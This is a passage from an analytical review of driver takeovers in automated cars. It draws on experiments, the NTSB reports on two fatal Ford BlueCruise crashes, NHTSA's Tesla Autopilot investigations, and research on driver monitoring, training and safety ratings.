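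A driver who has switched off the automation may not yet be ready to drive. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) recorded where 30 people looked, probably on the same drives. They used a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden human drives while the car appears to drive itself. When asked to take over, the participants looked away from the road ahead and towards the instruments. Bazilinskyy and colleagues summarise the main result as that visual attention to the road can take "at least 15 seconds" to return to the level of normal manual driving.

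Some glances away from the road ahead may have been useful, such as mirror checks, so the participants were not necessarily unaware of the traffic for 15 seconds. But a driver who takes over after six seconds could spend the next nine driving with less attention on the road than usual. At 130 km/h, she would cover 325 metres in that time.

| Time since the request | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
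|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (average takeover time in the meta-analysis) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 5.1 s (average time to hands on the wheel in the DEKRA experiment) | 85 m | 184 m |
| 10 s (earliest normal start of the minimal risk manoeuvre) | 167 m | 361 m |
| 15 s (attention to the road back to normal) | 250 m | 542 m |

### The Dutch driving assessors

Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners for the Dutch licensing authority and should be unusually good at takeovers. In November 2024, they took the assessors into real traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel, dummy pedals and a television screen showing the view through the windscreen. A professional driver at the front, hidden by a partition, imitated a Level 3 system limited to 60 km/h. The assessors could switch the simulated automation on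 and off with two buttons and had to say aloud what they were thinking.

Ten assessors took part, but the analysis covered only eight because of faulty sound recordings. They received 54 non-urgent takeover requests, shown on an orange screen, and 34 urgent ones, shown on a red screen. Four of the urgent requests had escalated from non-urgent ones. The assessors also took control 43 times without a request, typically because the car had fallen behind the traffic or left a gap that made it easy for others to cut in. If every request led to a takeover, about a third of all takeovers were unprompted.

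The assessors kept checking the mirrors and neighbouring lanes, although Level 3 allows a driver to look away. One assessor briefly checked a phone. The researchers still conclude that the group in effect treated the car as Level 2, and ask whether drivers can ever disengage as fully as Level 3 assumes.

The experiment only weakly supports that doubt. The researchers had told the assessors that their main task was to monitor the system and take over whenever they felt it necessary. The assessors also had to watch for their motorway exit, and talking aloud about the traffic would make almost anyone look at it. They knew the automation was simulated. They also watch how people drive for a living, and the researchers warn that ordinary drivers may trust the system too much.

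The number of unprompted takeovers also depended partly on the experimenter. One often issued non-urgent takeover requests, while the other three more often let a situation develop, such as a large gap opening, until the assessor took over.

When a takeover request came, almost all the assessors pressed the buttons at once and looked for the reason during or after the takeover. One agreed that it had been "just a startle reaction". In a real Level 3 car, an instant takeover could put a driver in charge before she knew what was around her, unless the car first checked where she was looking, as UN Regulation 157 requires. The experiment cannot show how well the assessors would have driven next, because the professional at the front was still driving.

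### When no request comes

DEKRA also tested how drivers respond when the car fails without warning. A few minutes after the takeover request, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane. None of the 49 participants took control safely and in time. Six reacted when the car was already partly in the oncoming lane and just kept it from leaving its own lane completely. Another 40 reacted too late or not at all.

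The participants were doing only what Level 3 permits, and some may have trusted the organisers of the test-track experiment to keep them safe. Even so, the result suggests that a person who is busy with something else offers almost no protection against a silent failure.

UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* describes a simulator experiment that supports the same conclusion. The study, led by Camila Correa-Julian of UCLA, involved 72 people. The probability of a collision was 6% with a timely warning and as high as 52% without one. Heavy traffic increased drivers' mental workload and often outweighed the benefit of the warning. The researchers designed the events to be difficult, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often takeovers go wrong on ordinary trips.

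### Trust and performance in the same drivers

If feeling safe makes drivers worse at taking over, the drivers who trust the car most should perform worst. DEKRA and Correa-Julian both measured trust and takeover performance in the same people, as a test of this idea requires. But neither account reports whether the people who trusted the car more took over later or less safely.

DEKRA reports that trust fell overall during the drive, and that it fell about as much after a request with a clear explanation as after a false alarm. After a false alarm, participants watched the traffic and the car's controls about 44% of the time, up from 35%. Despite this added attention, nearly everyone still missed the drift into the oncoming lane.

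Participants in Correa-Julian's study were generally comfortable letting the car drive in easy conditions and preferred to intervene in complex or uncertain ones. That is a sensible pattern of trust, but these preferences don't show how well people take over.

The closest evidence comes from the test-track experiments on supervised driving, in which all the drivers who crashed reported trusting the car. But drivers in those experiments were supposed to be watching the road, so the result may not apply to a Level 3 driver responding to a request to take back control.

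So far, measured ability seems more informative than a driver's confidence. *Highly automated driving*, a paper from December 2025, found that hand-eye coordination, among other abilities, predicted a successful takeover, while more complex tests of visual attention did not. Confidence would be a useful guide if it reflected such abilities, but the study does not show whether it does.

Researchers could test whether confident drivers fail more often by comparing drivers' predictions with their results, but they would need many more participants than usual. If one driver in ten fails, a study of 30 people produces only about three failures, which is too few to tell.

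### Whether ten seconds is enough

Several reviews support giving drivers about ten seconds to take back control. A 2017 review of 17 studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, concluded that ten seconds was adequate. Hua and colleagues cite research in which about seven seconds was acceptable and drivers performed best with more than ten. They also cite an experiment in which ten seconds was enough for drivers to deal safely with a simple road blockage.

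Other experiments suggest that drivers need longer. Hua and colleagues cite an argument that ten seconds may be too short for someone who has been reading or using a tablet. In a 2014 simulator study, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to stabilize it fully, partly because the automation switched off at unpredictable moments. Hua and colleagues conclude that drivers may need 12 to 15 seconds or more in demanding situations, but still recommend "at least 10 seconds" as a general rule.

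Much of this disagreement is about what the driver should have achieved by the end of the time budget. Ten seconds seems to be enough for most people to put down what they are holding and begin to drive, but it may not be enough for them to watch the road as they normally would. If Hua and colleagues are right that switching back from another task can make driving less stable for up to five minutes, no practical budget could guarantee a complete recovery.

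Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed time budget for taking back control suits every driver and situation. In the experiments they tabulate, researchers recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds. These recommendations depend heavily on which budgets the researchers tested. In 8 of the 11 experiments, they recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one. In one of the other three, they tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and recommended 10 as a compromise between safety and efficiency. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, but they were judging comfort.

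Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long this particular driver will need and add a margin:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from the experiments in their table. The total, 8.65 seconds, is less than ten. But participants in the DEKRA experiment took an average of 5.1 seconds just to get their hands on the wheel. If a driver's takeover time were that long, the same buffer would bring the total to 11.1 seconds. Liang and colleagues think slower drivers may also need a larger buffer, because what slows them down often makes the rest of the task harder too.

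An adaptive budget makes most sense for events known well in advance. If the car's camera shows that the commuter is holding a phone, the car could announce a motorway exit several seconds earlier than usual. When an obstacle has just come into sensor range, the car can gain time only by slowing down. It could also underestimate how long the driver needs and warn her too late. If it warns her much too early, she may see no reason for the request and ignore it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore expect takeovers to improve as the budget grows and then gradually worsen, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

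The case against giving drivers a fixed amount of time to take over is stronger than the case against a fixed minimum. Regulation 157 sets ten seconds only as a minimum, so a manufacturer can already give a slow driver more. The evidence supports keeping such a minimum and warning earlier whenever the car can predict the event. Neither measure helps a driver who takes over immediately, as the Dutch assessors did with their buttons, because she gives up the remaining time.

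### What the minimal risk manoeuvre adds

In many experiments, the car hits an obstacle if the driver doesn't take over within the time budget. A car that meets Regulation 157 brakes to a stop instead, so a slow response is much less dangerous than in those experiments.

Suppose a car holds its speed for ten seconds after a takeover request and then brakes at 4 m/s². From 60 km/h, it stops about 14 seconds and 200 metres after the request. From 130 km/h, it needs about 19 seconds and 520 metres. If the driver takes 12 seconds to respond, the car is already braking. If the driver is asleep or, like four of DEKRA's participants, never tries to take over, the car brakes to a stop on its own.

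The manoeuvre does not protect a driver who takes over after three seconds and then swerves into the next lane, because the car has already given her control. It also does not help with a silent failure, because the car starts the manoeuvre only after detecting a reason to stop.

Stopping in a live lane is also dangerous on a clear motorway, because drivers behind may be approaching at 130 km/h with only the hazard lights to warn them.

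## Crashes during a handover and crashes without one

A car can warn its driver only about trouble it has detected, so what she could have done to prevent a crash depends first on whether she received a takeover request. Crashes in which control passed to the driver, or should have, fall into four kinds:

- The driver answers a request too late.
- The driver answers in time but badly, for example by swerving into another car.
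- The driver takes over without a request, on purpose or by accident.
- The system fails silently, so no request comes and the driver does not step in.

Some crashes are borderline. If a collision warning sounds a fifth of a second before impact, nobody could act on it, so it makes more sense to count the crash as a silent failure than as a late response by the driver.

The most detailed crash reconstructions involve Level 2 systems that failed without warning the driver. Takeovers that the system did not request appear in a few hundred crash reports, from Level 2 cars and from test vehicles with trained drivers. Nearly all the evidence on late or poor responses to takeover requests comes from simulators and test tracks. These differences in evidence do not show which kind of crash is most likely in a given car. Level 2 cars vastly outnumber Level 3 cars, and a Level 2 system is not required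 to detect its own limits, so it often issues no takeover request.

### Requests answered late or badly

To determine whether a driver responded late or badly to a takeover request, investigators need a record of when the car issued the request and what the driver did next. Experiments provide this record, but even on a test track the car may not issue a request. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests near Chengdu in which two experienced drivers drove Level 2 cars from two makers into bends and towards stationary obstacles. Neither car issued a takeover request in any run, although the cars gave other warnings in some runs.

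The researchers treated those warnings as takeover requests and concluded that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. Those minimums are doubtful. The drivers were supposed to take over after a warning only if the car failed to respond, so the times probably include some waiting.

A takeover request may also endanger surrounding traffic. *Control Transitions in Level 3 Automation* (2023), a study from the German Aerospace Center, simulated a two-lane road on which traffic sped up from below 60 km/h to as much as 100 km/h. Level 3 cars approved only up to 60 km/h had to return control to their drivers as the traffic accelerated. While waiting for the driver, each car widened the gap in front of it, which held up the vehicles behind.

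The researchers compared these Level 3 cars with automated cars that could keep driving themselves up to 100 km/h. The Level 3 cars caused more risky interactions when the road was close to capacity and they made up at least a fifth of the traffic. The effect became negligible when the cars could anticipate the handover. The study measured times to collision and the braking needed to avoid one, not crashes, so it supports a concern about early Level 3 systems but doesn't show that anyone has been hurt this way.

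### Drivers who take over unasked

Some drivers take over without knowing it. In a Tesla on Autopilot, turning the wheel far enough switches off the automatic steering but can leave the cruise control on. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), drivers appear to have done this unknowingly in 111 crashes. The agency analysed 55 of these in detail and found that in 43, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering, usually by running off the road. These drivers probably believed that Autopilot was still steering.

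Deliberate takeovers are best documented in California, where companies testing automated vehicles must report disengagements, meaning switches from automated to manual driving. Khan, LeMaster and Najm analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024). Drivers, rather than the systems, began 89% of the 8,216 disengagements in 2022 and 84% of the 6,562 in 2023. Many were precautionary, because test drivers had instructions to take over if in any doubt. An ordinary commuter is more likely to wait and see whether the car can handle the situation.

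The reports are a poor measure of how often the systems fail. Each company decides what counts as a disengagement. Waymo, for example, simulates what would have happened without the driver and leaves out cases that would have ended safely. Apple filed 73% of the 2022 reports. Companies also reuse phrases, so only about 4% of the descriptions across the two years were distinct.

Khan and colleagues also summarise an analysis of more than 2,500 reports from 2021. It attributed 69% of disengagements to shortcomings such as missed objects or wrong predictions of what other road users would do, and 14% to faults in software, hardware or other systems. Only 8% were cases where the system correctly switched itself off without a hazardous situation arising. This is discouraging for Level 3, which depends on the car detecting when the driver must take over. But a driver who takes over at the first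 doubt leaves the car no chance to request it, so these systems may be better at detecting problems than the figure suggests.

The reports also don't show how dangerous it is to take over. Between September 2014 and November 2018, test vehicles in California disengaged 159,840 times and had 124 crashes in 3.7 million miles. The ratio is about one crash per 1,300 disengagements, but many of the crashes may have been unrelated to a takeover.

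NHTSA's analysis of US crash reports, which Espeland presented in February 2026, comes closer. Its yearly percentages imply that in about 90 of 1,437 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, a safety driver had deliberately switched off the automation shortly beforehand. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the test vehicle struck the other one in 8 of 24 crashes after such a takeover, compared with 1 of 30 when a safety driver was aboard and the automation was still on.

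Hasty steering by the safety drivers could explain the difference. Or they may have taken over because a collision was already likely. Krikorian's crash in his Tesla raises the same question. A crash report seldom shows what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

### The two Ford BlueCruise crashes

The clearest accounts of silent failures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two crashes from early 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary car at night. BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways.

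| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 pm | 3:16 am |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Time the stationary car was in view | About 12 s | About 5 s, if no traffic blocked the view |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s | Mostly on the central screen | Towards the windscreen |
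| Braking or evasive steering by the driver | None | None |
| Braking or evasive steering by the car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The alerts were instructions to look at the road, not takeover requests. They did not mean that the car had detected a hazard or needed the driver to intervene.

In San Antonio, the Ford's driver was a 44-year-old man following directions to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Police at the scene found no signs of intoxication. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead of him in the centre lane of a straight, lit motorway. The alert eight seconds before impact meant he had just looked away from the road for at least five seconds, during which the Honda had come into view.

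In the last five seconds, the car covered about 167 metres. The driver looked at the screen for between 1 and 1.6 seconds at a time, with three short glances at the road in between. The NTSB's report puts his total time looking at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. His last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. Shortly before, a woman driving ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid the same Honda, so an attentive driver could have avoided it.

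The Ford did not brake either, and at that speed it was unlikely to. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control ignored stationary vehicles by design, because Ford worried that the car would mistake signs or bridges for vehicles and brake suddenly. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, had no such speed limit, but it needed strong agreement between camera and radar before braking. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle in these conditions with enough confidence to brake. This left the driver as the only dependable safeguard on a fast road at night, though he may not have known it.

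Even late braking could have greatly reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury. The NTSB calculates that full braking from 146 feet (45 metres) away would have cut the impact speed to about 39 mph. According to a study it cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The gaze data contradict this, although someone who has just been in a fatal crash has reasons to say he was paying attention whether or not he believes it.

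The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. It attributes the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. It lists the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, but the investigators could not determine why he had stopped.

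Overreliance is a reasonable explanation, although the driver declined an interview with the NTSB and its evidence about his state of mind is indirect. Distraction alone does not prove overreliance, because people also read navigation screens in cars they steer themselves. But it is hard to look away for five seconds at 75 mph while steering by hand, because the car soon drifts, and BlueCruise removed that reminder to look up. The driver also knew the system well and went back to the screen after two alerts.

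### Alcohol and speed in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia crash is harder to attribute to overreliance. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a motorway, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Both men were outside their cars or getting out when the Ford hit the Elantra, and both died.

The Ford's driver was a 23-year-old woman. The NTSB estimates from a hospital test that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. She had also used cannabis, but investigators could not tell how recently.

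The car's camera classed her gaze as directed at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel, in line with the road. The gaze classification therefore does not show whether she was looking at the road or the phone.

She was also driving about 27 mph above the limit. At 45 mph, she would have had a clear view of the Elantra for up to 7.9 seconds instead of about five, and her car would have carried less than half the energy into the collision. The NTSB also considers it more likely that the car's collision warning and emergency braking would have helped at that speed.

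She may have had a view of the stationary cars for less than five seconds, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden them until it swerved around them, much as the lead vehicle did in Victor's test-track experiments. The Ford's recorder covered only the last two seconds before impact, so the NTSB could not establish when the Genesis changed lanes. The system was still tracking the Genesis 1.8 seconds before impact and registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before. It called for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds.

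The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with her distraction, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It listed two contributing factors, her speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the function that ties the car's speed to the speed limit.

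The evidence for overreliance is where the driver held her phone and the alert 26 seconds before impact. But the investigators never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. Drunk drivers also hit stationary cars without automation, and alcohol alone could explain both the phone and the missing response. The speeding also seems to have begun without BlueCruise. According to Ford's data, the car was travelling at 77 mph nearly two minutes before the crash, when the system was available but not switched on.

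BlueCruise may still have contributed by keeping the car in its lane while she looked at the phone, but the evidence does not show whether she would have put the phone down if she had been steering. The San Antonio crash therefore better supports the claim that a competent, sober driver can rely on a Level 2 system until someone is killed.

### Silent failures in hundreds of Tesla crashes

Two crashes are too few to show how common this pattern is. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Autopilot, which it closed with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency set aside 489, for example because it had too little data or because another driver was at fault. The remaining 467 were the 111 accidental overrides, 145 cases in which the car left the road on a slippery surface, and 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Fourteen people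 died in the frontal collisions.

For 109 of the frontal collisions, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in 8. Five seconds is ample time for an attentive driver, so the 59 longer cases strongly suggest inattention. The other 50 are less clear, because in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, drivers at Level 2 took a little over two seconds on average just to begin responding.

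In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. The data exclude drivers who braked in time to avoid a crash, so 82% is not the rate at which drivers miss Autopilot's failures.

NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" existed between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency inferred those expectations from how drivers behaved rather than by asking them. A driver looking at her phone may trust the car too much, or she may not be thinking about it. Either way, she leaves the car to deal with a hazard it may not detect.

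Tesla is prominent in this evidence partly because carmakers differ in how they learn of crashes. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the US total, while Ford filed 35. Tesla learns of many crashes automatically from data its cars transmit. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Other makers' systems may fail more often than their few reports suggest.

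### The last second before impact

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, drivers could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with suitable data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

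At 70 mph, a car travels 31 metres in a second. If the system hands over control one second before a collision, hardly anyone could understand the situation and avoid the crash. A record that shows only who was in control at impact will identify the driver, although the system was driving for almost the whole approach. The record therefore has to show when the handover happened and whether the driver still had time to act.

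The finding does not show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the driver would take the blame. NHTSA does not say why the system switched off. Collision warnings sounded in most of the 16 crashes and emergency braking intervened in about half, so the cars had often detected something by then. Tesla's statistics would still count such a crash because of their five-second window.

Sometimes the system fails by switching off. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a crash in October 2022 in which a Level 2 car entered a curved motorway exit without slowing down. The assistance then switched off without a warning or a takeover request, and the driver swerved only just before the car hit the guardrail. A record of the moment of impact would again show manual driving, and might even make it look as if the driver had taken over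 and steered badly.

In another crash, that December, a car's driver-assistance system drove it towards roadworks marked with cones and signs. The car hit a works vehicle from behind, with no warning beforehand.

The Ford crashes show how easily such evidence can be lost. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded BlueCruise's operation saved nothing about the crash. Investigators used data from other units in the car to establish that the system was on, and they needed Ford's help to decode it. The NTSB says that without this help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was in use in either crash. US rules do not require cars to record this information. The European Union requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems, which in effect covers Level 2.

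### Why the US crash data cannot settle Level 3

A Level 3 crash should be easier to classify if the car records its takeover requests. The NHTSA analysis that Espeland presented contains almost no information about such crashes, because it covers Level 4 and 5 systems and only four of its 1,493 crashes involved an "L3 prototype".

Most of the vehicles could not have handed over control because they had no safety driver aboard. The share of light-vehicle crashes without a safety driver aboard rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Any safety driver aboard was there to supervise a test, whereas a Level 3 customer may be reading e-mail. Test drivers' takeovers are therefore a poor guide to customers' takeovers, and four prototypes are too few to correct for the difference.

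The analysis also covers only the United States, so it provides no evidence of how Level 3 cars have fared in Japan, Germany or China. To tell whether drivers there had crashed after responding too late or badly to a request to take over, researchers would need to know the time of each request, the driver's first response and how the car moved afterwards. Carmakers have been reluctant to share even basic details of how their systems hand over control. According to *Control Transitions in Level 3 Automation*, manufacturers in the European research projects L3Pilot and Hi-Drive restricted what they disclosed, citing competition.

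## Whether monitoring, warnings and training correct overconfidence

In the half-minute before the San Antonio crash, BlueCruise twice alerted the driver to look at the road, but he went back to the screen. Such alerts, and lockouts that temporarily bar a driver from using the system, are meant to change what drivers do. Training, instructions and displays of what the car has detected are meant to change what they believe.

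A measure can correct drivers' behaviour or their overconfidence without correcting both. For example, camera monitoring kept one Tesla driver from writing e-mails at the wheel but may not have reduced the driver's trust in the system.

### How a car infers attention

The simplest way to monitor drivers is to measure torque, the turning force their hands apply to the steering wheel, but torque is a poor sign of attention. In the month-long Autopilot trial by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of the alerts but, according to IIHS, apparently weren't moving it enough for the sensor to register. A driver can also nudge the wheel without looking up.

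Newer systems use a camera that follows the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns her gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen or the central screen, and the car issues an alert if she looks away from the road for longer than a set limit. If she does not respond, the alerts become more insistent, and some cars then slow down and lock her out of the system. At every stage, the car responds to where she looks or what her hands do. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

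A driver can face the road while thinking about something else, or while looking at something between her and the road. She can also see a hazard and expect the car to deal with it, as many of the drivers who crashed in Victor's test-track study apparently did. Even a perfect eye-tracking camera would have classed those drivers as attentive until they crashed.

### What the NTSB asked of Ford and the regulators

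Ford's system treated a driver as distracted only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver glanced at the road three times, resetting the timer each time. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Each of his final glances at the screen was within the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for the design of in-car devices, but together they were dangerous because there were so many and he saw so little between them.

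After the Philadelphia crash, investigators sat a man in the same model of car with a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, the monitoring system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera was on the steering column, facing him, so its field of view did not include the space between the wheel and the windscreen.

The NTSB contrasts this with the stricter criteria of the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for consumers. To earn its top safety ratings, a car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds. It must also detect when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within any 30, a count that resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Under the second rule, the San Antonio driver would have received a third alert before the crash unless he had looked ahead for two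 seconds at a stretch, but he might not have heeded it.

In April the NTSB (2026) sent Ford and the regulators non-binding recommendations. It asked Ford to make its monitoring detect accumulated short glances away from the road, and tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Alerts should reach drivers in more than one way, and early enough to minimize the time they look away from the road. The NTSB also asked Ford to prevent BlueCruise from operating when automatic emergency braking is off, and to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit while using the system.

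The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems, and to require those cars to record when the system was on and what alerts it gave. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing Level 2 systems, including their maximum speeds. The NTSB had already asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop and then require driver monitoring standards. NHTSA has continued its research but has set no standard. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

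### Whether reminders make drivers feel protected

Safeguards might encourage overconfidence. A driver who knows that the car will alert her may feel free to look away until it does. In Klebelsberg's terms, the alert would then raise her subjective safety and add less objective safety than intended.

The Autopilot trial gives this worry some support. Its 14 drivers had never used partial automation before. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the number that escalated to a stronger alert fell by 64%. Drivers also spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues conclude that the drivers had learned the sequence of alerts and found gaps in it to do other things.

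This shows that drivers used the reminders as a timer, but not that the reminders made them feel safer. The trial had no comparison group without reminders, and a month of uneventful driving could have made drivers less attentive anyway. It is also unclear whether the change made driving more dangerous. Long lapses are riskier than short ones, but as IIHS notes, short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little value.

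The best reply to the objection is that the drivers did learn to do what Autopilot required, which was to nudge the wheel. Only 72 of the 3,858 alerts (about 2%) escalated because the driver responded too slowly. A system that required drivers to look at the road for two seconds might teach them to do that instead, and Mueller, Gershon and colleagues take their findings as evidence that robust safeguards can make driving behaviour safer. But looking for two seconds would not prove that a driver had understood what she saw.

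The evidence on lockouts is weaker. Twelve of the 16 lockouts in the trial involved the same driver, and the first few evidently did not deter that driver. The 64% fall in escalations is also based on only 72 events, and the same driver may account for much of it.

### Teaching limits and teaching responsibility

According to *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023), driver training usually explains where the system will not work. A simulator experiment, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), compared this approach with training that stressed the driver's responsibility, and with no training. A system monitored every participant's attention. Training about responsibility improved driving behaviour, but training about the system's limits did not. Drivers did better still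 in events that the training had covered.

A likely reason is that drivers who are given a list of limits tend to relax when none of them applies. Responsibility also covers unlisted failures. But a simulator session cannot show whether drivers will still apply the lesson after a year of commuting without a system failure. Participants in the Autopilot trial grew more distracted over the month, even though they had begun with half an hour of instruction and an hour of training on the road.

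Training may also improve how drivers supervise the car without changing how much they trust it. Devdiscourse's *AI-powered driving systems may trigger complacency* describes research in which education had no significant effect on trust but affected how drivers monitored the system and responded to emergencies. Drivers whose trust grew more were also more likely to disengage mentally. If growing trust causes that disengagement, training may leave one cause of complacency in place.

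The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either Ford crash. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the San Antonio driver could not have learned from the owner's manual that the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles at his speed. Still, he knew he was supposed to watch the road, and doing so would have been enough to avoid the crash.

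### What displays can and cannot correct

A display can show the driver which vehicles and lane markings the car has detected. Jeevanandam and Jain cite a study that, according to its title, found that displaying the system's awareness of its situation increases drivers' trust. That would help a driver who trusts the car too little, but it could worsen overconfidence unless the display also reveals the car's mistakes.

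Hua and colleagues report that exposure to Level 3 systems also raises trust and acceptance, which they see as a reason for education and hands-on practice. But they list overtrust among the causes of misuse, which in the studies they reviewed included sleeping and leaving the driver's seat. More trust therefore doesn't show that training or a display has worked. To show that, an experiment has to measure whether drivers supervise or take over better, and whether their trust rises and falls with what the car can do.

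Displays are least useful in a silent failure. In Philadelphia, the system registered the stationary car only just before impact, so until then a display could at best have shown an empty lane. The driver would have had to compare the display with the road to notice the error, and a driver who is watching the road hardly needs the display. An uncertainty display has a similar weakness, since it will show no uncertainty when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong reading.

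### Keeping the driver's hands in the task

The NTSB considers it more effective to design systems that keep drivers involved than to rely on instructions and warnings. One example is cooperative steering, the Ford and Nissan design in which lane centring stays on while the driver steers. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura of systems that yield to a lighter touch on the wheel. These systems hold the centre of the lane less precisely, and drivers rely on them less because they can feel the difference. The design changes both what drivers believe about the system and how they behave, but it only helps in systems that require hands on the wheel.

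The owner survey by Mueller and colleagues is consistent with this. The researchers showed owners videos of an empty motorway, a pickup with a trailer hugging the lane line, and the trailer swerving in and out of its lane. Owners of cars with cooperative steering were more likely to want to steer towards the side of the lane in all three situations, and to want their hands on the wheel in the two involving the pickup. However, these were only intentions, and people who like to steer may choose such cars.

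Holding the wheel may speed up a driver's response once she has decided to act, without helping her decide. That would explain why findings differ. Mueller and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers steered sooner, and with smaller corrections, if their hands were already on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues found no such advantage when drivers met an obstacle on a test track.

### The IIHS and Euro NCAP tests

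In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards in 14 Level 2 systems. It rated 11 poor, two marginal, one (the Lexus Teammate) acceptable and none good. The table shows four of the areas tested, as described in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

| Area | Main requirements | Systems that met them all |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Notices a covered camera or face, a downward gaze and hands that are not ready to steer | None |
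| Attention reminders | Two types of alert within 10 s; a third type or a slowdown before 20 s | Lexus Teammate, both Ford systems, GM Super Cruise |
| Emergency procedures | Slowdown within 35 s, call for help, lockout for the rest of the drive | GM Super Cruise |
| Safety features | Works only with the seat belt fastened and with emergency braking and lane-departure prevention on | Lexus Teammate, GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 |

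Ford's systems passed every test of attention reminders, though the Mustang Mach-E was rated poor overall. In the reminder test IIHS describes, the driver deliberately looked away and kept doing so, whereas the San Antonio driver kept glancing up. A car can therefore pass such a test and still fail to detect a pattern of distraction that ends in a fatal crash. Some results are also out of date; for example, the Tesla software predated a December 2023 recall.

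Euro NCAP grades assisted driving separately from its star ratings. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), a car receives up to 100 points for how much it assists and up to 100 for how well it keeps the driver engaged. Only the lower of the two scores counts:

assistance competence = min(vehicle assistance, driver engagement).

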